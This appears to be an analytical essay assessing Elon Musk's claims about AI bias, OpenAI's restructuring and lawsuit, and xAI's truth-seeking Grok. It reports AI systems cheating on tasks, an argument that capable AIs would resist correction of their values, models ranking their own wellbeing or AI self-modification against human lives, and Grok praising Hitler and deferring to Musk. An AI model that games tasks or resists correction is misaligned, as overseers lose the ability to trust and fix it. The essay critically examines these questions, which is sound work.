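The task also affects the results. Trhlik and colleagues presented the same choices inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blogger's script, and with no task. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, with saving lives above receiving money, but rankings of human lives in different regions were among the least stable. They also measured the ratio between two outcomes' scores, which isn't the same as counting lives. For the typical pair, the highest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

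Musk's figure of 20 therefore measures how some models answer one kind of question. His statement that only Grok weighed lives equally is right about the follow-up's race and sex comparisons but wrong as a general claim, because GPT-4o also treated nationalities equally when it had a neutral option.

### Is the bias progressive, and who put it there?

Musk's claim that models lean left has better support. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between 150 American policy proposals and, for comparison, had a model simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages. The AI models had similar preferences to one another, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning bias.

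But models can also be biased the other way. Kerche and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make 20.3 million comparisons of places and found that it favoured rich, white and Western ones. Trhlik and colleagues retested this with five models and 15 countries. Claude, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model Qwen leaned towards poorer countries on questions such as which has cooler people. All five models moved further towards poorer countries when writing a video script, and towards richer ones when they had no task, which is how researchers usually test them.

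Musk blamed the bias on San Francisco, which he called the "woke Kool Aid Aquarium", where people no longer notice what they are swimming in. He said activists there had hijacked the "information superweapons" that nearby engineers built. This explains OpenAI better than it explains DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model gave almost the same race figures as GPT-5. However, DeepSeek's model didn't share every progressive preference. It was the only one tested that favoured native-born Americans over various groups of immigrants.

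The training text is more likely to be the common cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values grow more alike as the models get larger, and suspect that overlapping training data is responsible. Trhlik and colleagues also say that early training, rather than later feedback, is probably why values shift with the task.

When Rogan said people had clearly programmed in the unequal weighting of lives, Musk said yes, but then gave a different explanation. He said a model trained on the internet will repeat what it finds there unless somebody actively pushes against it. On that account, the raters' main fault is that they don't correct the model enough, which is a much less sinister charge than programming an AI to lie.

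Correcting a model may also be easier than Musk suggests. He said Google had been "marinating" in the woke mind virus so long that it was "down in the marrow". Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model from Meta to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another AI model played the assembly's members, using profiles based on American census data. The retrained model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly shrank. Larger models may be harder to retrain, and an assembly of real people might choose differently.

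### The same danger without the politics

Musk's story about misgendering depends on an old idea in AI safety, that a badly specified objective becomes dangerous when a capable system pursues it literally. Mazeika and colleagues repeat a standard example in which an AI is told to make dinner, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. Musk made a similar comparison in 2023 when, according to The Independent, he likened AI to a genie that grants wishes and said such stories don't usually end well for the person who lets the genie out.

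Neither example involves progressive ideas, and the danger in the misgendering story doesn't depend on them. An AI whose only goal was to prevent cancer, burglary or blasphemy could also succeed by eliminating all humans. The danger comes from giving a very powerful AI an absolute goal and no other values to restrain it, and the result would be just as deadly if the goal were conservative.

Progressive bias would be the main danger only if companies turned progressive norms into absolute rules more often than other norms, and future AIs treated those rules as goals for the world. The Gemini pictures are some evidence for the first condition, but only from one company's product. Musk offered no evidence for the second beyond the story itself.

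Some of the stranger results in this research have no obvious politics. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Trhlik and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose between preventing an AI from modifying itself and preventing one death in each of seven world regions. While writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the self-modification higher for six of the regions. With no task, it didn't do so for any. A company that removed all of the "woke mind virus" from its training would still have to deal with answers like these. It would also have to deal with the effects of whatever objective it chose instead, including truth, which Musk favors.

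## Why Musk says he built xAI: OpenAI's change and a truth-seeking Grok

Musk has twice started an AI company because he didn't trust the people already building AI. The first was OpenAI, in 2015. Musk Wiki quotes him telling Rogan in February 2025 that he had wanted "something that was the opposite of Google", because he thought Google wasn't paying enough attention to AI safety. OpenAI was going to be a nonprofit that published its work for anyone to use. Musk said he came up with both the idea and the name.

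Musk says OpenAI is now "closed-source and for maximum profit". Sportskeeda's *Elon Musk reveals his biggest prediction about AI* quotes the comparison he gave Rogan, in which a donor pays to save part of the Amazon rainforest, but the charity chops down the trees and sells the lumber.

Musk didn't always give this explanation. In 2023 his complaint about ChatGPT was that it was woke. In November 2024 he described Grok as "very similar to ChatGPT" except for the "woke parameters", according to the transcript in *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* (2024). In his two long discussions of AI in October 2025, he left out OpenAI's founding and said he had started xAI to influence the direction of AI. Whether OpenAI betrayed Musk is a separate question from whether Grok is safer.

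### What the founders wrote to each other

OpenAI replied to Musk in two blog posts, in March and December 2024, which included old emails. In 2017 the founders realized they would need far more money than donors were likely to give, and discussed a for-profit arm. OpenAI says Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. That September he had a for-profit company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies registered for the purpose.

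Two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that the structure would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk replied that they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. In early 2018 he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and he left the board soon afterwards. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

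In a January 2016 email, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, not that everyone should see the science, and Musk replied, "Yup."

Musk's rainforest comparison is weaker because he had himself discussed a for-profit OpenAI in which he would hold a majority stake. But when the talks about control broke down, he did ask for a nonprofit, and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told him he was still enthusiastic about that structure. In private notes from that November, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman wrote that it would be a lie to profess commitment to the nonprofit and then convert three months later. Musk seems to have objected mainly to a for-profit OpenAI that somebody else controlled, but his co-founders had given him some reason to think OpenAI would stay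 a nonprofit.

### The bid, the restructuring and the trial

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and sued again in federal court in August. On 10 February 2025, 18 days before he told Rogan the rainforest story, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board refused. In *Emergency pod*, an interview recorded that month, the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui said most people saw the offer as a game of chess. If OpenAI wanted to buy its way out of the nonprofit's control, it would now have to pay close to $100 billion.

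OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, three days before Musk's next appearance on the show. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new for-profit company and kept the power to appoint the company's board. The foundation therefore still has formal control, though investors and employees own most of the shares.

The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

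Musk called his loss a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He is right that the jury never reached the substance of the case. The Decoder (2026) reports that he sought $134 billion and that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing. The jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI's lawyers were right that his donations came without conditions.

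A claim of this kind is late only if the person knew, or should have known, about the harm years before suing. The verdict is therefore more consistent with the emails than with the story Musk told Rogan, in which a donor discovers one day that the trees are gone.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge thought he might struggle there, because when the time limit expired is a question of fact. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot". In June another judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of getting an engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI hadn't shown OpenAI induced any theft.

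OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout the main trial that Musk was suing to slow a competitor. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that he denied it and that the timing of his filings did little to help him. He could easily have had that motive as well as the one he gave.

Musk has also talked to Rogan about the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law. Balaji died in San Francisco in November 2024. The city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and the police found no evidence of foul play. In October 2025 Musk told Rogan that it looked to him like murder and called for a proper investigation. He said he wasn't accusing Altman of involvement, though some of his other remarks about Altman were less careful. None of this is evidence about OpenAI's approach to safety.

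### Spectator or participant

In October 2025 Musk told Rogan that he had spent more than 20 years saying AI should slow down. He said he then realized he could be either a spectator or a participant, and that a spectator can't really influence where AI goes.

If Musk changed his mind, he did so quickly. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on the most powerful models for six months, and he launched xAI less than six months later (Fortune, 2023). He had registered the company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out. Most of xAI's first dozen people, counting Musk, had worked at Google or DeepMind.

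A reasonable argument for starting another AI lab is that if several companies are going to build superintelligence anyway, one more adds little to the danger, and its founder gets to choose how at least one system turns out. Governments are also more likely to listen to someone who runs a leading lab than to someone who writes open letters. Musk had tried persuasion for years and thought it had failed.

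But he had been a participant before. He founded OpenAI for the same reason, as a safer alternative to Google, and by his own account it became a second Google. The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic also said they wanted to develop AI more safely. Each new company that enters for this reason adds a competitor, which leaves all of them less time to be careful.

Musk would have a good answer if xAI's structure prevented it from changing as OpenAI did. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI over its retreat from its founding purpose.

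### Why a curious AI would keep people around

Musk wants to make AI safe by making it curious and "maximally truth-seeking", by which he means never forcing it to believe something false. He told Rogan in October 2025 that such an AI would want to foster humanity because people are much more interesting than a bunch of rocks. He said he loves Mars but finds it kind of boring, with a tall mountain and a big ravine but no animals, plants or people.

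Truth-seeking has advantages. An AI with accurate beliefs will make fewer blunders, and one that also reports those beliefs honestly is easier to supervise. Musk uses one phrase for both qualities, although an AI could know the truth and still lie about it. Neither quality determines what an AI wants, just as a doctor and a poisoner can agree on every fact about arsenic and still have different aims. Philosophers and AI researchers have long made this point, and Musk partly concedes it, because he told Rogan he wanted a truth-seeking AI "with good values" that "loves humanity". An AI that loved humanity would probably look after it, but mostly because of that love rather than its truth-seeking, and he didn't explain how xAI would train an AI to love humanity.

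Curiosity is supposed to fill the gap, but Musk compares people with rocks, while a superintelligence would be choosing between people and everything else it could do with the same land, energy and matter, such as building stranger minds or bigger telescopes. People would have to be the most interesting option, or close to it, even after the AI had studied them for a thousand years, and it might still need only a few of them.

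People can be curious about an animal and still harm it. Scientists in American laboratories kept chimpanzees for decades because they found them so interesting, and infected them with hepatitis to learn how the disease worked. Those scientists wanted to know the truth, but the chimpanzees needed people to care what happened to them. The National Institutes of Health didn't announce the end of its chimpanzee research until 2015.

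Musk used chimpanzees to argue the opposite. He told Rogan that humans could wipe out every chimp and gorilla if they tried, but instead they try to preserve the animals' habitats, though he admitted there had been some encroachment. In 2018 he had argued that humans hardly think about chimps at all, which is closer to most chimps' experience. The people who protect chimps do so out of concern for the animals, and they are losing in many places, which makes this a rather bleak model for the good outcome.

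Musk restated the argument in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said xAI's mission was to understand the universe, and that an AI with this mission would want to see intelligence spread and to see what became of humanity. He also thought it foolish to assume that people could control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected when commenting on the interview that wanting to understand the universe doesn't imply keeping humans around. Musk would need to explain why humanity's future is worth more to such an AI than the other things it could investigate, and calling humanity "interesting" isn't enough.

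### Values in a system that nobody controls

Musk expects nobody to control superintelligence, but he relies on the values that people instil in it. These positions are compatible, since parents who can't control their adult children can still hope that they keep the values they were raised with.

There is even an argument that a capable AI would resist changes to its values, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system pursuing it keeps that goal. An AI that loved humanity would try to make sure that its successors did too. By the same reasoning, an AI with slightly wrong values would resist correction just as firmly.

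If nobody can control the finished system, nobody can repair it, so Musk's plan requires the people who train it to get its values right the first time, before they have seen what it does with real power. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander preferred an AI that follows human instructions, at least at first, partly because its makers would get a second chance if they made a mistake. Musk might reply that a superintelligence will stop following instructions anyway, but that would be a reason to delay building one until the training is reliable, as he used to recommend.

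Truth-seeking also makes the problem harder in one respect, because a system that questions everything it has learned may come to question the values its makers gave it. Musk wants an AI that will reject what its trainers tell it when they are wrong about diversity but keep what they tell it about loving people, and he didn't tell Rogan how it would distinguish the two.

### Embarrassing the competition

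Rogan asked Musk how Grok would help if it had to compete with AIs captured by an ideology. Musk said one truth-seeking AI would be enough, because people could compare it with the others and ask why those were "sexist and racist". The embarrassment, he said, would make the other companies improve. He said his purchase of Twitter had forced other social networks to be more truthful in the same way.

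Some evidence supports this. Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within weeks of the public ridicule, and in January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and copied X's system of user-written notes. Meta's change may not have made Facebook more truthful, though, and Donald Trump's election victory two months earlier probably influenced the company at least as much as Musk did.

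Public embarrassment pushes companies to fix the faults people can see. If Musk is right that rival models are still biased but have learned not to show it, shaming the companies has only made the bias harder to detect, which is worse than leaving it visible.

One good AI also isn't enough if the danger is extinction. People can switch from a chatbot they dislike, but that wouldn't protect them from a superintelligence that had decided to kill everyone. Safety would then depend on the worst of the very powerful systems, and a well-behaved Grok would help only if it could stop the others, which Musk didn't claim it could do.

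### How Grok has behaved

In the February 2025 episode, Musk called Grok "at least aspirationally" a maximally truth-seeking AI. Five days earlier, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI, and the company removed the instruction.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted, when X users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes to them more strictly and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

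In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and explained that an update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok too ready to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The update included instructions to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not at fault. That may well be true, but it would also mean that a few sentences of instructions were enough to override whatever values xAI had trained into the model.

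Grok 4 came out the next day, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found nothing in the prompt that told it to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then told it to rely on its own analysis.

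This last episode is the most awkward for Musk's theory, because Grok apparently inferred whose approval mattered without anyone asking it to. Musk told Rogan that October that getting Grok past the "bullshit" on the internet had taken immense effort, and that the breakthroughs were recent. Somebody at xAI has to decide what counts as bullshit. In June 2025 Musk had said he would use Grok to rewrite all human knowledge, delete the errors, and then train on the result. That could make a model more accurate or make it agree with Musk, and people inside the company might not be able to tell which had happened.

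Musk has also given Grok aims that have little to do with truth. In November 2024 he told Rogan that Grok was supposed to do whatever people asked as long as it was legal. When they asked it on air for a vulgar roast of transgender swimmers, the jokes were feeble and rather sympathetic, and the two men decided that Grok was going woke and needed work. In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated Grok after people on X used it to produce sexualized pictures of real women and, in some cases, children.

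There is now also a measure of how honestly Grok carries out tasks. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, which shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from the company that Musk says betrayed its mission, cheated in 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's results varied widely, from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating on a task isn't the same as holding false beliefs, and Grok may well have cheated without any false belief about what it was doing. But if truth-seeking is going to keep people safe, it has to affect how an AI acts, and so far the comparison reflects worse on xAI than on OpenAI.

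### Inside SpaceX

xAI is no longer a separate company. It merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over the combined business in February 2026. Musk's reason was that AI will need more electricity than companies can easily supply on the ground, so he wants to run it on solar-powered satellites. The profile of him that accompanies *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* reports that he hopes to launch a million tons a year within about three years.

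SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, in what the same profile calls the largest offering in history. Grok therefore belongs to a listed company whose shareholders expect a return. Musk accuses OpenAI of existing for maximum profit, but a nonprofit still appoints its board.
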